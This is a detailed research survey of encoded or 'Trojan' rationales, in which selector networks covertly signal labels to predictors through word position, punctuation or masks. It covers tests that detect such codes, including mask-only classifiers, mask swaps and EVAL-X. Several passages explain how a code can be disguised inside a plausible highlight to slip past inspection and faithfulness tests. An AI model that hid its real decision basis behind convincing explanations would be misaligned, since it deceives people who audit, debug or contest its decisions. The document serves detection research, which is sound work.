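A person would want the selection in the middle row, because it includes both the switch c and the bit that matters. It does not encode, but it is longer than the encoding selection and only ties with it on both entropies. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness together therefore rank the encoding selection, which leaves out c, above it. Always selecting a does not encode either, but it fails because the inputs left out predict the label better than a does.

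Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can also pass the comprehensiveness test by adding the code to a good rationale. It could pick all the real evidence plus a cue, and the predictor could respond only to the cue. In the beer reviews, it might pick "pours" along with "cloudy and brown" when the label is negative, and the final full stop along with "golden and clear" when it is positive. The highlight contains everything a person would look for, so the code is harder to notice than it would be alone.

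This disguise uses extra tokens, so a length penalty counts against it. It can also reveal the label in the unselected text. If that text keeps a blank wherever the selector took a token, a blank in first or last place reveals the label, and the comprehensiveness condition fails. The three-bit selection avoids this problem because its pattern of blanks reveals only c, which by itself gives no information about y.

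Azzolin and colleagues change the sufficiency test instead. Their test keeps the rationale in place, removes various other parts of the input, and reruns the whole model, including the selector. If removing "cloudy and brown" flips the prediction while "pours" remains, then "pours" was not sufficient for the model as a whole. They tried this on models they had trained to highlight a particular punctuation mark for each class of film-review sentence. With up to 50 removals per sentence, the test rejected 49% to 62% of the rationales, depending on the model. A simpler test, which removes everything outside the rationale at once, rejected 8% to 51%. The simpler test can miss a code because the selector may assign the same label to the stripped input by default.

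The stricter test may reject good rationales, because removing parts of a text can change a model's prediction even when the model uses no code. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk in order to catch more bad rationales. The test also can't detect irrelevant tokens that accompany all the relevant ones, such as those in Zheng and colleagues' disguised code.

### Whether a coded rationale is faithful

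Researchers agree on how these codes work but disagree about whether the resulting rationales are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call them "faithful, but functionally useless". They note that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if the predictor provably received nothing else, and a coded rationale meets that standard. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between what the model does and what people take a highlight to mean. A person might suppose that the model summarized the text and then decided from the summary, or that it decided first and then marked the evidence for its decision. The design guarantees neither, because the selector can choose the label before it selects any tokens and then signal that label with a token that isn't evidence for it, such as a comma.

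They want the model's actual behaviour to match the behaviour that people will attribute to it. They don't aim to make highlights more convincing, because a convincing highlight can also accompany a wrong decision and hide how the model reached it.

Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, calls coded rationales unfaithful, because a faithful explanation should reflect the model's true reasoning. Holvoet treats the code as something the two networks learn through joint training and measures it by a difference in accuracy:

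unfaithfulness = accuracy of the model's own predictor − accuracy of an independent predictor

Both predictors receive the same rationales, but the independent one could not have learned the code. The measure works for arbitrary codes such as "pours" and "awful", but it would be zero in the three-bit example because either predictor does best by repeating the bit it receives.

Azzolin and colleagues call their green and violet explanations "unambiguously unfaithful" because every graph contains both nodes, so a model that relied on them alone could only guess. An accurate model must be using something else, which the explanation leaves out. Puli and colleagues similarly argue that in encoding generally, inputs outside the rationale control what goes into it, so the rationale does not reflect how the selector produced it.

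Much of this disagreement comes from applying "faithful" to different things, either the predictor alone or the whole model. The predictor received only the word "pours", but the model did not label the review negative because of that word. Jacovi and Goldberg use the narrower standard to show that it is inadequate. For anyone affected by a decision, the whole model matters, including the selector, and by that standard a coded rationale is unfaithful.

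Zheng and colleagues draw a broader conclusion. They accept that the rationale causes the predictor's output, but deny that it is an explanation while the selector remains opaque. The last layer of an ordinary image classifier also receives only a condensed representation of the image, and hardly anyone accepts that representation as an explanation, because a black-box network produced it. They apply the same reasoning to condensed text. Even a selector that picks the three most positive or most negative words may do so only after a hidden classifier has chosen the label, in which case the highlight would look sensible but would not explain the decision.

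Zheng and colleagues trained two models to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, to find out how well people can understand a selector. They replaced single nouns, verbs or adjectives with words of similar meaning, such as "piece" with "slice". Human raters checked 100 of these replacements and found that 91 preserved the sentiment and that, in all 91, the same rationale would still support the prediction.

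The researchers looked only at replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced word, often five or more words away from it.

Graduate students with machine learning experience then saw ten examples of a model's selections and were asked to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, while guessing would give about 40. The study was small, but it gives no evidence that the students learned how the selector worked from examples alone.

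These results support the claim that selectors are hard to understand, but they are not evidence of a code. A selector that encodes nothing might also switch between two equally good words after a small change, and the students would have had trouble predicting that too. The argument about opacity is also broader than the problem of Trojan rationales, since it would apply to any opaque selector, with or without a code.

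Jacovi and Goldberg also disagree with Zheng and colleagues about the order in which a model should select and predict. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the predictor label the full text first. The selector then looks for a highlight from which the same predictor gives the same label. The highlight cannot pass the decision to the predictor, because the predictor has already decided. However, the highlight is meant only to support the decision and may leave out some of what influenced it.

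Zheng and colleagues want the selector to gather evidence impartially before the predictor weighs it. They object that checking a highlight in Jacovi and Goldberg's scheme means running the predictor on text with gaps, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly highlighted texts in the predictor's training. Zheng and colleagues' approach has a harder requirement, because someone would have to verify that the selector is impartial.

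### Dispute, debugging and advice with a coded rationale

The practical problem is clearest in the three uses of highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. For example, the highlight "awful" would mislead someone who wanted to dispute the positive label for "pours golden and clear , smells awful .". They might reasonably object that "awful" should have counted against the beer, but the predictor responded only to the word's position. Or they might object that the model ignored "golden and clear", but the selector based the label on exactly those words.

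Coded selections mislead debugging in a similar way. Suppose the selector misclassifies "pours hazy and golden" as negative and signals that label by picking "pours". A developer sees an irrelevant highlight and concludes that the model used the wrong part of the text, when it actually used the right part and misclassified it. The developer might then train the selector to imitate highlights made by people. The selector could learn to pick a plausible highlight, "hazy and golden", and still misclassify the phrase as negative.

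A reader who wants advice on which part of the review matters learns nothing from "pours". Jacovi and Goldberg add that an incomprehensible highlight can make a person distrust a well-founded prediction. A disguised code has the opposite effect, because the reader sees sensible evidence and trusts a predictor that ignored it.

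## Tests that read the label from the mask or shuffle the selection

A selector can hide a code in a highlight that looks sensible, so inspecting highlights is an unreliable way to find one. A more direct test trains a new classifier without the words, using only the mask or a count of commas and capital letters. If the classifier can still recover the model's decision, the selection carries information about the label in features that readers would not think to check.

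### Recovering the decision without the words

Jacovi and Goldberg tried this on three designs. Two of them, the model of Lei and colleagues and a 2019 model by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, use joint training. The 2019 model replaces the trial-and-error sampling of masks with a method that gradients can pass through. The third, FRESH by Jain and colleagues, trains its parts one after another. An ordinary classifier first learns the task from full texts. A scoring rule then marks the tokens that seem to have mattered most to that classifier, and a new predictor learns the task from those tokens alone, without ever influencing the selection.

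For each model, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict the model's decision from its string of zeros and ones. The six datasets were: sentences from film reviews (SST-2), news stories on four topics (AG News), whole film reviews (IMDB), biomedical articles that compare treatments (Evidence Inference), newsgroup posts on 20 topics (20News) and reviews of electronics (Elec). The table gives the percentage of decisions recovered. The distance from chance, calculated before rounding, is in brackets. A dash means training did not converge.

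| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 59.7 (+9.7) | 62.8 (+12.8) | 52.2 (+2.2) |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 (+16.4) | 42.4 (+17.4) | 35.4 (+10.4) |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 (+19.1) | – | 54.2 (+4.2) |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 (+0.1) | – | 38.9 (+5.6) |
| 20News | 5.0 | – | 9.5 (+4.5) | 11.1 (+6.1) |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 (+10.8) | – | 58.4 (+8.4) |

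Only one score, for Lei and colleagues' model on the biomedical articles, is practically at chance. The jointly trained models usually reveal more about the label than FRESH does, but FRESH reveals more on Evidence Inference and 20News.

Their other experiment looked for codes in the type of token. A small network received ten numbers for each rationale: the counts of commas, full stops, dashes, escape characters, ampersands, opening brackets, closing brackets, asterisks and capital letters, and the total number of tokens. Such counts can predict a label even when nobody has selected anything, since some kinds of text simply contain more capitals. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore used the same ten counts from the full text as the baseline:

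| Dataset | Counts from the full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 41.4 | 46.8 (+5.4) | 47.7 (+6.3) | 43.3 (+1.9) |
| IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 (+6.6) | – | 52.5 (+1.2) |
| 20News | 8.9 | – | 9.7 (+0.8) | 12.5 (+3.6) |
| Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 (+4.0) | – | 57.7 (+1.3) |

On AG News, the baseline is 16 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so the selection by Lei and colleagues' model adds about five points rather than 22. Every gap is positive, but several are small. A gap of one or two points is weak evidence because the table has no margins of error and only one baseline for each dataset, although the three models' decisions differ.

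### Information present and information used

In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, the results prove only that nothing in the design guarantees that a predictor ignores these signals, not that any predictor uses them. A mask can reveal the label without a code in several ways.

Some of the information may have little to do with the selection. The chance figures are one divided by the number of classes, which is too low a baseline if a model favours one label. If FRESH gave the same label to 39% of the biomedical articles, a classifier could score 39% by always guessing that label. The mask is also as long as the text, so its length helps predict the label if, say, unhappy customers write longer reviews. Giving another classifier strings of zeros of the same lengths would show how much of the score comes from length and from favoured labels.

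Masks can also track the label even when the selector isn't passing the label covertly, because evidence for different classes can appear in different places. For example, if sports stories name a team in the first few words and business stories mention a share price near the end, a selector that picks the team and the price produces masks that separate the two topics perfectly. According to *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), evidence is typically close to the end of the document in a set of film reviews and in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Such a tendency reveals the label only if the position differs between classes.

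The same objection applies to the counts. A highlight that contains the names of players and clubs has many capital letters, so a classifier that counts capitals will do well on sports stories even if the predictor uses the names themselves.

Rong and colleagues found an extreme case in images. They used existing methods to score how much each pixel mattered to an image classifier, turned the scores into masks, and trained a new network to name the object from the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. None of the masks came from a selector trained with a predictor. A plausible reason for the high accuracy is that the masks trace the shapes of objects, which are often enough to recognise a horse or a ship.

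FRESH supports the same point for text. Its selector cannot have adapted to its predictor, and in Jain and colleagues' version the predictor receives only the extracted snippet, without the tokens' positions in the original text. The mask still predicts decisions better than chance on all six datasets, so it contains some information about them that the predictor cannot use. FRESH is an imperfect control, because its scoring rule depends on a classifier that has learned the labels, and its predictor can still learn any regularity in the snippets that happens to correlate with a label, such as a stray punctuation mark.

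The difference between the FRESH scores and the others, such as the 15 points on IMDB for Lei and colleagues' model, is not necessarily due to the code. The selectors may pick different kinds of evidence, and their masks could differ for that reason.

### How large the signal is

If the mask fully coded every decision, a good enough classifier would recover all of them. The next table therefore compares the mask-only scores with the models' own results on the true labels, as Jain and colleagues reported them for the best-scoring version of each model. The models' results are macro-F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms for each class and average over the classes.

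| Dataset and model | Chance | Mask only | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, Lei and colleagues | 25 | 41 | 92 |
| AG News, Bastings and colleagues | 25 | 42 | 77 |
| AG News, FRESH | 25 | 35 | 91 |
| SST-2, Lei and colleagues | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| SST-2, Bastings and colleagues | 50 | 63 | 60 |
| SST-2, FRESH | 50 | 52 | 81 |
| Evidence Inference, Lei and colleagues | 33 | 33 | 53 |
| Evidence Inference, FRESH | 33 | 39 | 68 |

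The comparison is rough because the two papers trained their models separately and used different measures. It fails for Bastings and colleagues' model on SST-2, where the mask appears to predict better than the model does. Jain and colleagues' version of that model did badly, but Jacovi and Goldberg list a version with only 3.3% more errors than a full-text model, so the two figures probably describe very different models.

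On AG News, a network that relied on the signal in the mask alone could not reach 92 if that signal identifies only 41% of its decisions. It is fairly safe to conclude that most of the decisions depend on something else, which may be the meaning of the words or a code in the tokens.

The strongest case for a mask code is Lei and colleagues' model on IMDB, at 69.1%. If the model's decisions are evenly split, this accuracy means that the mask holds at least 0.11 of the one bit needed to give the label:

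1 − H(0.691) ≈ 0.11

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The same calculation for FRESH gives 0.005 bits. Both are lower limits, since a better classifier might extract more from the same masks. A code that the selector uses for only some of the reviews would fit the result, and so would honest selections whose positions differ somewhat between good and bad reviews.

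### Changing the selection while the predictor stays the same

To find out whether the predictor uses the mask, an experimenter has to change the mask and observe the predictor's output. The experimenter runs the selector once, edits its selection, and passes the result to the trained predictor. If the selector ran again on the edited text, its new selection could also encode the label.

| Test | Stays fixed | Changes | Result that indicates a code |
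|---|---|---|---|
| Lay the mask over another text | Mask | Words | Output follows the text that the mask came from |
| Swap masks within and between classes | Receiving text | Class of the text that supplies the mask | Output depends on that class |
| Move the tokens or close the gaps | Tokens and their order | Positions | Output shifts towards the label that the new positions signal |
| Replace words with neutral ones | Mask and part of speech | Meaning | Output stays the same |
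| Replace a token with an equivalent | Mask and meaning | Exact token | Output changes |

No study appears to have published results from any of these five tests on the predictor of a trained selector-predictor model. The published experiments below are the most similar to them.

### Putting one text's mask on another

The code that marks negative reviews by their first word and positive ones by their last gives the negative review "pours cloudy and brown , smells wonderful ." the mask 10000000. When this mask is applied to "pours golden and clear , smells awful .", it passes on only the first word, "pours", and the predictor outputs "negative" because of the word's position. An honest selector gives the negative review the mask 01110000. When that mask is applied to the other review, it passes on "golden and clear", and the predictor outputs "positive" based on what those words mean.

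Real texts rarely line up this well. A borrowed mask usually selects more or less random words, and the experimenter has to pair texts of equal length or stretch the mask to fit. Random words can still be informative. Jain and colleagues showed people randomly chosen continuous passages from film reviews, each about 30% of the review, and the readers identified the sentiment correctly in 84% of cases, compared with 65% for the same number of scattered words. A predictor that reads the words could therefore remain fairly accurate under a borrowed mask. The evidence for a code is an output that changes to the label of the text that supplied the mask, rather than high accuracy after the swap.

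Swapping masks both within and between classes makes this measurable. Each receiving text gets one mask from a negative text and one from a positive text, and the experimenter calculates

Δ = P(output negative | mask from a negative text) − P(output negative | mask from a positive text)

averaged over the receiving texts. The first-or-last-word code gives Δ = 1. If the masks have no influence, Δ is 0. Both borrowed masks make an equally strange input, so the strangeness should largely cancel out.

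A value above 0 can have an innocent cause. If masks from negative reviews tend to select the end of the text, and reviewers of every opinion put their complaints there, those masks will select more complaints. To check for this, the experimenter can give the predictor the same words in fixed positions. If the difference vanishes, the predictor was responding to the words' positions; otherwise, the difference comes from the words themselves.

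Carton and colleagues published a swap of this kind, but they use it during training. Their extra network predicts from the unselected words, and without the swap it could identify an abusive comment from the blanks alone. They sort each batch of comments by how abusive the labels say they are. Each comment keeps its label but has an even chance of keeping its own mask or taking the mask of the comment at the mirrored rank, so the most abusive comment can get the mask of the least abusive one. On average, the blanks then no longer correlate with the label, and the network has to rely on any attacks left in the words.

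Carton and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the network trains partly on selections it will not receive later. They compared models with and without the extra network but did not test the effect of removing the swaps, so their results do not show how much the network would otherwise have relied on the blanks.

### Moving the chosen tokens

In this test, the predictor receives the same tokens in the same order but in different positions. Under the first-or-last-word code, moving "awful" from seventh place to first changes the output from positive to negative. Removing the gaps between tokens is one version of this test, but it does not disrupt a code based on the number of tokens. If the predictor already receives the tokens without gaps, as in FRESH, the experimenter can only test their order. Shuffling the tokens can destroy meaning, for example by separating "not" from "good", so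 the experimenter should move whole phrases.

A change in output does not by itself prove a code, because models can be sensitive to position for other reasons. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested a rationale model on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, with a misleading sentence inserted into the passages. The model's F1 score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. The paper suggests that such models learn positional biases from the dataset, as full-text models do. A more specific test for a code is to move tokens from a negative review to the positions the selector normally uses for positive reviews. If there is a code, the output should be positive.

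Another option is a predictor that never receives positions. In a machine-translation experiment in *The Explanation Game* (2020), one system chooses a few words of the source sentence and sends them to a second network, which guesses the next word of the translation. The second network receives the words ranked by importance, without their order in the sentence. The first system therefore can't use positions as a code, although it could use the ranking as one. Training one predictor with positions and another without them, on the same selections, would show how much positions help prediction, but some of that help may come from legitimate use of position.

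### Replacing the chosen tokens

Replacing the selected tokens can expose both kinds of code, but the results that reveal them are opposite. To test for a mask code, the experimenter removes the meaning and keeps everything else. "Cloudy and brown" might become "weekly and local", which keeps the parts of speech in the same places but doesn't describe how a beer looks. If the predictor still outputs "negative" with the same confidence, it is probably responding to the positions or the number of tokens. It could also be outputting its default class, so the test has to include reviews of both classes.

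To test for a token code, the experimenter replaces a token with another that has the same meaning. If a comma stands for "negative", replacing it with a semicolon should disturb the prediction, even though the meaning would be the same to a reader. Zheng and colleagues also replaced words with near-synonyms, but they reran the whole model and studied how the selector's choices changed, so their experiment doesn't isolate the predictor's response.

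*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) shows how to separate these factors more finely in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. The experiment interrupts a model before it has settled on an answer and replaces the contents of the 64 positions that hold its written reasoning. There are five replacements: reasoning from a run with the same evidence, reasoning from a run with the opposite evidence, reasoning from a run with no evidence, a scrambled copy of the opposite-evidence reasoning, and blanks. The scrambled copy fills the same positions with the same tokens in a different order. Three models, 150 items, two kinds of evidence in the receiving run and five replacements make 4,500 runs.

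The scrambled copy would be just as useful for testing a highlight. If "brown cloudy and" changes the predictor's output as much as "cloudy and brown" does, the effect comes from the set of tokens or their positions and doesn't depend on the phrase being readable. That result would be compatible with a code, but also with a predictor that uses the meanings of "cloudy" and "brown" and ignores grammar.

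### Why swapping whole explanations is not enough

Published shuffling experiments mostly concern free-text explanations, and they move each explanation as a whole. *NILE* (2020) describes a system that writes explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then uses them to predict the label. When each sentence pair received a random explanation of the same form from another pair, the accuracy of one version fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, about chance for three labels. Another version had appeared more faithful in a test that erased parts of the input, because its explanations scored higher for sufficiency, but the shuffle showed that its predictions depended much less on the explanations.

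*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) applies a similar control to a network that has to identify one of eight hidden states from a written rationale. With rationales and claims paired at random, accuracy ranged from about 8% to 17%, around the chance level of 12.5%. The paper concludes that the network uses the content of the rationales.

Where a code is possible, a fall in accuracy after swapping explanations does not show that the predictor understands them, because the code moves with the explanation. Suppose the selector chose "awful" in seventh place for the positive beer review, and this rationale is given to the negative one. The predictor outputs "positive" and accuracy falls. Accuracy would also fall if a predictor that understands words received a meaningful explanation from a review with the opposite label. Swapping whole explanations can therefore reveal a predictor that ignores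 them, but it cannot distinguish one that understands them from one that decodes them unless part of the explanation stays with its original review.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) swaps explanations among the worked examples in a language model's prompt. Swapping typically lowered performance compared with explanations chosen for their faithfulness. Explanations from an unrelated dataset lowered it consistently, but the models kept a good part of their accuracy. Because the models also saw the examples, the result concerns how much explanations help and has little bearing on whether a selector passes the label through its choice of tokens.

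### Inputs unlike the training data

In all the tests that edit a selection, the predictor's output may be arbitrary, because the predictor was trained only on selections that its selector made, not on borrowed masks or moved words. Zheng and colleagues raise the same objection to Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to run the predictor on text with gaps.

A predictor can respond to a mask even when it shares no code with a selector. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that hiding a small part of a picture made convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, name the wrong object, whichever part was hidden. The networks seemed to base their answers on the pattern of missing regions, although no selector had taught them to do so.

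Making the mask hard to detect can reduce the problem. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to identify replaced pixels. The network made almost no errors when all the replaced pixels had one fixed value. The task became much harder when the researchers instead estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours and added a little noise.

Replacing the fixed value with noisy estimates also changed the results of evaluations that retrain a classifier on images with some pixels removed. Removing the most important pixels first should rank explanation methods similarly to removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the fixed value and 0.61 with the noisy estimates. This suggests that the retrained classifiers had been using information in the mask.

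*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) fills the gaps left by unselected features during training with random draws from the values that each feature normally takes. A test on text could similarly keep the chosen words in place and fill the other positions with words from other texts. If the predictor had relied on the mask, its accuracy should fall. But a random filler word may itself express sentiment, as "awful" does, so accuracy would fall somewhat even for a predictor that ignored the mask, and the experimenter would have to average over many fillings.

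It would be sensible to try each test first on models whose behaviour is known. Zheng and colleagues' recipe produces a model with a known code, because it selects one word for a positive label and two for a negative one, so the number of words reveals the label. The comparison should be a predictor that cannot have learned a code, such as one trained on randomly chosen words. If borrowed masks or neutral words disturb both predictors equally, the test is measuring their reaction to strange inputs rather than use of a code.

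## Tests that score the selection with an independent predictor

An experimenter can also leave the selection unedited and replace the predictor with an independent one that never trained with the selector. The new predictor has not learned that a lone comma stands for "negative", so it can use only the information in the tokens themselves. If accuracy falls, the size of the drop estimates how much of the label was passing through the code.

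The quality of the estimate depends on how the experimenter trained the replacement:

| Predictor that scores the rationale | What it trained on | Has it learned this selector's code? | Is it used to fragments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selector's own partner | This selector's rationales | If there is one | Yes |
| A new predictor | This selector's rationales | If there is one | Yes |
| An ordinary classifier | Whole texts | No | No |
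| EVAL-X | Random fragments | No | Mostly large ones |
| The partner of another selector | Another selector's rationales | Only by coincidence | Yes |

### How EVAL-X works

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X in 2021 as a way to detect encoded predictions. Applied to text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take a training text and flip a fair coin for each token. Keep the tokens that come up heads and blank out the rest.
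2. Train a classifier to predict the label from what remains. Flip the coins again each time the text comes up, so that the classifier receives many different fragments of it.
3. Stop training the classifier. Run the finished selector on new texts and give its rationales to the classifier.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy with that of the selector's own partner.

In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that maximize the average of

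log q(y | r ⊙ x; θ)

where q is the classifier's probability for the correct label y, and each element of the random mask r is 1 with probability one half.

The coin flips are independent of the text and its label, so the pattern of blanks contains no information about the label. If v is the set of positions that the coins keep, then p(y | r ⊙ x) = p(y | xᵥ). This probability is the one used in the stricter form of sufficiency, which counts only what the words themselves reveal. A perfectly trained evaluator would therefore ignore any information in the selector's choice of words.

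An eight-token beer review has 256 possible masks, and the coin flips produce each mask equally often for negative and positive reviews. The evaluator therefore can't learn that the mask 10000000 means "negative". If half of the reviews that begin with "pours" are negative, the evaluator can only guess when it sees that word alone, while the predictor trained with the selector is right every time.

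### Why a new predictor is not enough

An evaluator needs to be trained on selections that do not depend on the label. A new predictor trained on the selector's own rationales would be familiar with the kind of fragment it has to score. But under the first-or-last-word code, every lone first word in its training data would come with a negative label and every lone last word with a positive one, so it would soon learn the code and score as well as the original predictor.

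Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, uses this weakness to find codes. The models to be explained compute a sum of 16 random numbers with fixed weights. L2X, the design that picked a single pixel per digit, must select a fixed number of these inputs as the explanation. Karner trains two new networks to predict the sum. One receives the selected numbers in their original positions, and the other receives only the mask. A mask that contained no code would be almost useless for predicting the sum, because every number is as likely to be negative as positive.

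With 16 equal weights and selections of up to seven numbers, the network that received only the mask predicted the sum roughly as well as the one that also received the numbers. Judged only by the score of the network that received both, L2X would have seemed to pick informative numbers, when most of the information came from the mask. Karner also computed the best honest selections mathematically, and the mask-only network could predict almost nothing from their masks.

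Karner repeated the experiment with five other sets of weights. In all six cases, the coding was strongest when even the best fixed selection within the length limit would have explained less than half of the variation in the sum. This fits the idea that a code helps a selector most when the limit is too short to fit the evidence.

### Digits and chest X-rays

The clearest early demonstrations of EVAL-X use images. Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, which all train the selector and predictor jointly. INVASE, an earlier method from another group, penalizes the number of selected features instead of fixing it. BASE-X, which Jethani's group built for comparison, uses the same optimization technique as the group's proposed remedy but keeps joint training. For each method, the group chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model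 that received the whole image.

They used two tasks. One was recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 10,000 test images. The other was distinguishing chest X-rays that show an enlarged heart from normal ones, with 300 test images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Task and method | Own partner | EVAL-X | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 84.6 |
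| Digits, INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 42.8 |
| Digits, BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 35.9 |
| X-rays, L2X | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| X-rays, INVASE | 74.3 | 52.3 | 22.0 |
| X-rays, BASE-X | 74.3 | 51.7 | 22.6 |

L2X on digits is the extreme case, since EVAL-X could infer almost nothing about the digit from the single pixels L2X selected. EVAL-X scored 11.4%, the same as if it had always answered "1", because that digit makes up 11.35% of the standard MNIST test images.

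The other two results on digits are harder to interpret. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, which looks like signalling the label by leaving pixels out. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, so a code probably doesn't account for all of its 43-point drop.

Part of that drop may come from EVAL-X itself. Its training images keep each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, so they contain about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 340. A much sparser selection is unlike anything in its training data, whereas INVASE's own predictor was trained on exactly those pixels. Ellinson and colleagues raise a related problem with predictors trained in this way. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, and a single network has to predict well from all of them.

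The area under the ROC curve also supports this more cautious interpretation. It measures how reliably a classifier ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. On digits, L2X fell from 0.998 to 0.561 under EVAL-X, but INVASE fell only to 0.883 and BASE-X to 0.899. The selections made by INVASE and BASE-X must therefore have contained a good deal of evidence that EVAL-X could use.

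Selections from REAL-X, the proposed remedy, lost only 7.1 points on digits and 4.7 on X-rays, so switching to EVAL-X doesn't always cause a large drop. The comparison favours REAL-X, though, because its selector was optimised for a predictor trained in the same way as EVAL-X.

About half the X-rays show an enlarged heart, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. All three jointly trained methods fell nearly to that level. With only 300 test images, each score has a margin of error of almost six points either way, so the differences between the three don't show that one method is better than another.

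Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis, which depends on the width of the heart relative to the chest. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This ranking makes it less likely that the drops came only from a weak evaluator, although a radiologist may dislike a selection for reasons unrelated to a code.

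### A large omission with a small drop

Researchers can check a selection directly on artificial data, because they know which inputs determine the label. Jethani and colleagues generated examples made of 11 random numbers. The sign of the eleventh determines which of two groups of the other numbers decides the label, so the eleventh is a control-flow input and belongs in every explanation. Across three such datasets, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of examples, INVASE in 38% to 47% and BASE-X in 25% to 35%.

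Ellinson and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, training each model 20 times per dataset. INVASE selected the control-flow input, the eleventh number, about 51% of the time, and L2X about 58%. They explain that rates near one half are expected because the selector can pass on the number when it is negative and blank it when it is positive. The predictor learns that a blank means "positive" and loses no information it needs, but the explanation omits the number half the time. This was practically the only fault in INVASE's selections. When the researchers counted the eleventh number as selected in every example, the share of relevant inputs that INVASE found rose from 83–90% to more than 99%.

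The EVAL-X scores barely reflected these frequent omissions. In the 2021 experiment, accuracy fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points for INVASE and by 1.9 to 2.5 points for BASE-X. For L2X, which left out the control-flow input in most examples of two datasets, accuracy hardly changed, and it rose by 1.3 points on one of those datasets. The drop measures how much worse the predictions are without the code. This difference can be very small even when the explanation omits something essential.

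### A fact-checker that hides the claim

The most thorough experiment on text is in Holvoet's 2025 master's thesis, which uses the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Each example pairs a claim, such as "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", with a passage from Wikipedia, and the model decides whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. The model needs the claim to do this, which Holvoet confirmed by training BERT, a widely used language model, on the passages alone. Its test accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.92 for a BERT that also received the claims.

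The selector and predictor were both BERT networks, trained jointly, and the selector passed 10% or 20% of the input to the predictor. Holvoet added a penalty for each claim token the selector picked. If the predictor relied only on the meaning of the selected words, its accuracy should have fallen to about 0.56. The best models instead reached 0.80 with 10% of the input and 0.78 with 20%, while selecting 0% of the claim.

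The independent predictor, a BERT trained on whole inputs, scored 0.49 on the selections of each of these two models. Holvoet calculates unfaithfulness as the gap between the scores of a model's own predictor and the independent one, using the validation set, where both models' own predictors scored 0.82. Unfaithfulness is therefore 0.82 − 0.49 = 0.33 for both models.

The penalty pushed these models towards a code, so they show that joint training can produce one but not that it usually does. For that, the models without the penalty are more informative. Holvoet trained seven with each length limit, changing only the random seed. The share of the claim that they selected ranged from 2% to 94%. Five of the 14 runs had gaps between 0.27 and 0.37, as large as those of the penalized models. The table shows a selection of runs from both groups:

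| Penalty on the claim | Input selected | Claim selected | Own predictor, test | Own predictor, validation | Independent BERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Yes | 20% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| No | 10% | 2% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| No | 20% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| No | 20% | 42% | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| No | 10% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
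| No | 20% | 93% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

The last two rows are the runs with the highest validation accuracy. The thesis's summary gives their gaps as 0.03 and 0.07, but its full list of runs gives 0.00 for the second. Either way, a researcher who trained several models and kept only the most accurate would have found little sign of a code, although other seeds of the same design produced large gaps.

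The third and fourth rows are the most striking because nothing in the training discouraged those selectors from picking the claim. Selecting 2% of a ten-word claim means picking one word in every five claims, which seems far too little to explain a test accuracy of 0.75. However, the gaps in these rows may be somewhat too large, because they use the validation figures and both models did about ten points worse on the test set.

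Four of the five runs with large gaps used the 10% limit. This is consistent with the argument that shorter selections make codes more likely, but with seven runs per limit it could easily be chance.

### The unidentified channel

Holvoet also looked for the code and did not find it. The penalized selectors tended to pick nouns and numbers, rarely picked verbs, and often repeated themselves. One rationale, for a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, consists mostly of the word "papua". The thesis reports no pattern that separates supported claims from refuted ones, though a repeated word could signal the label, for instance through the number of repetitions.

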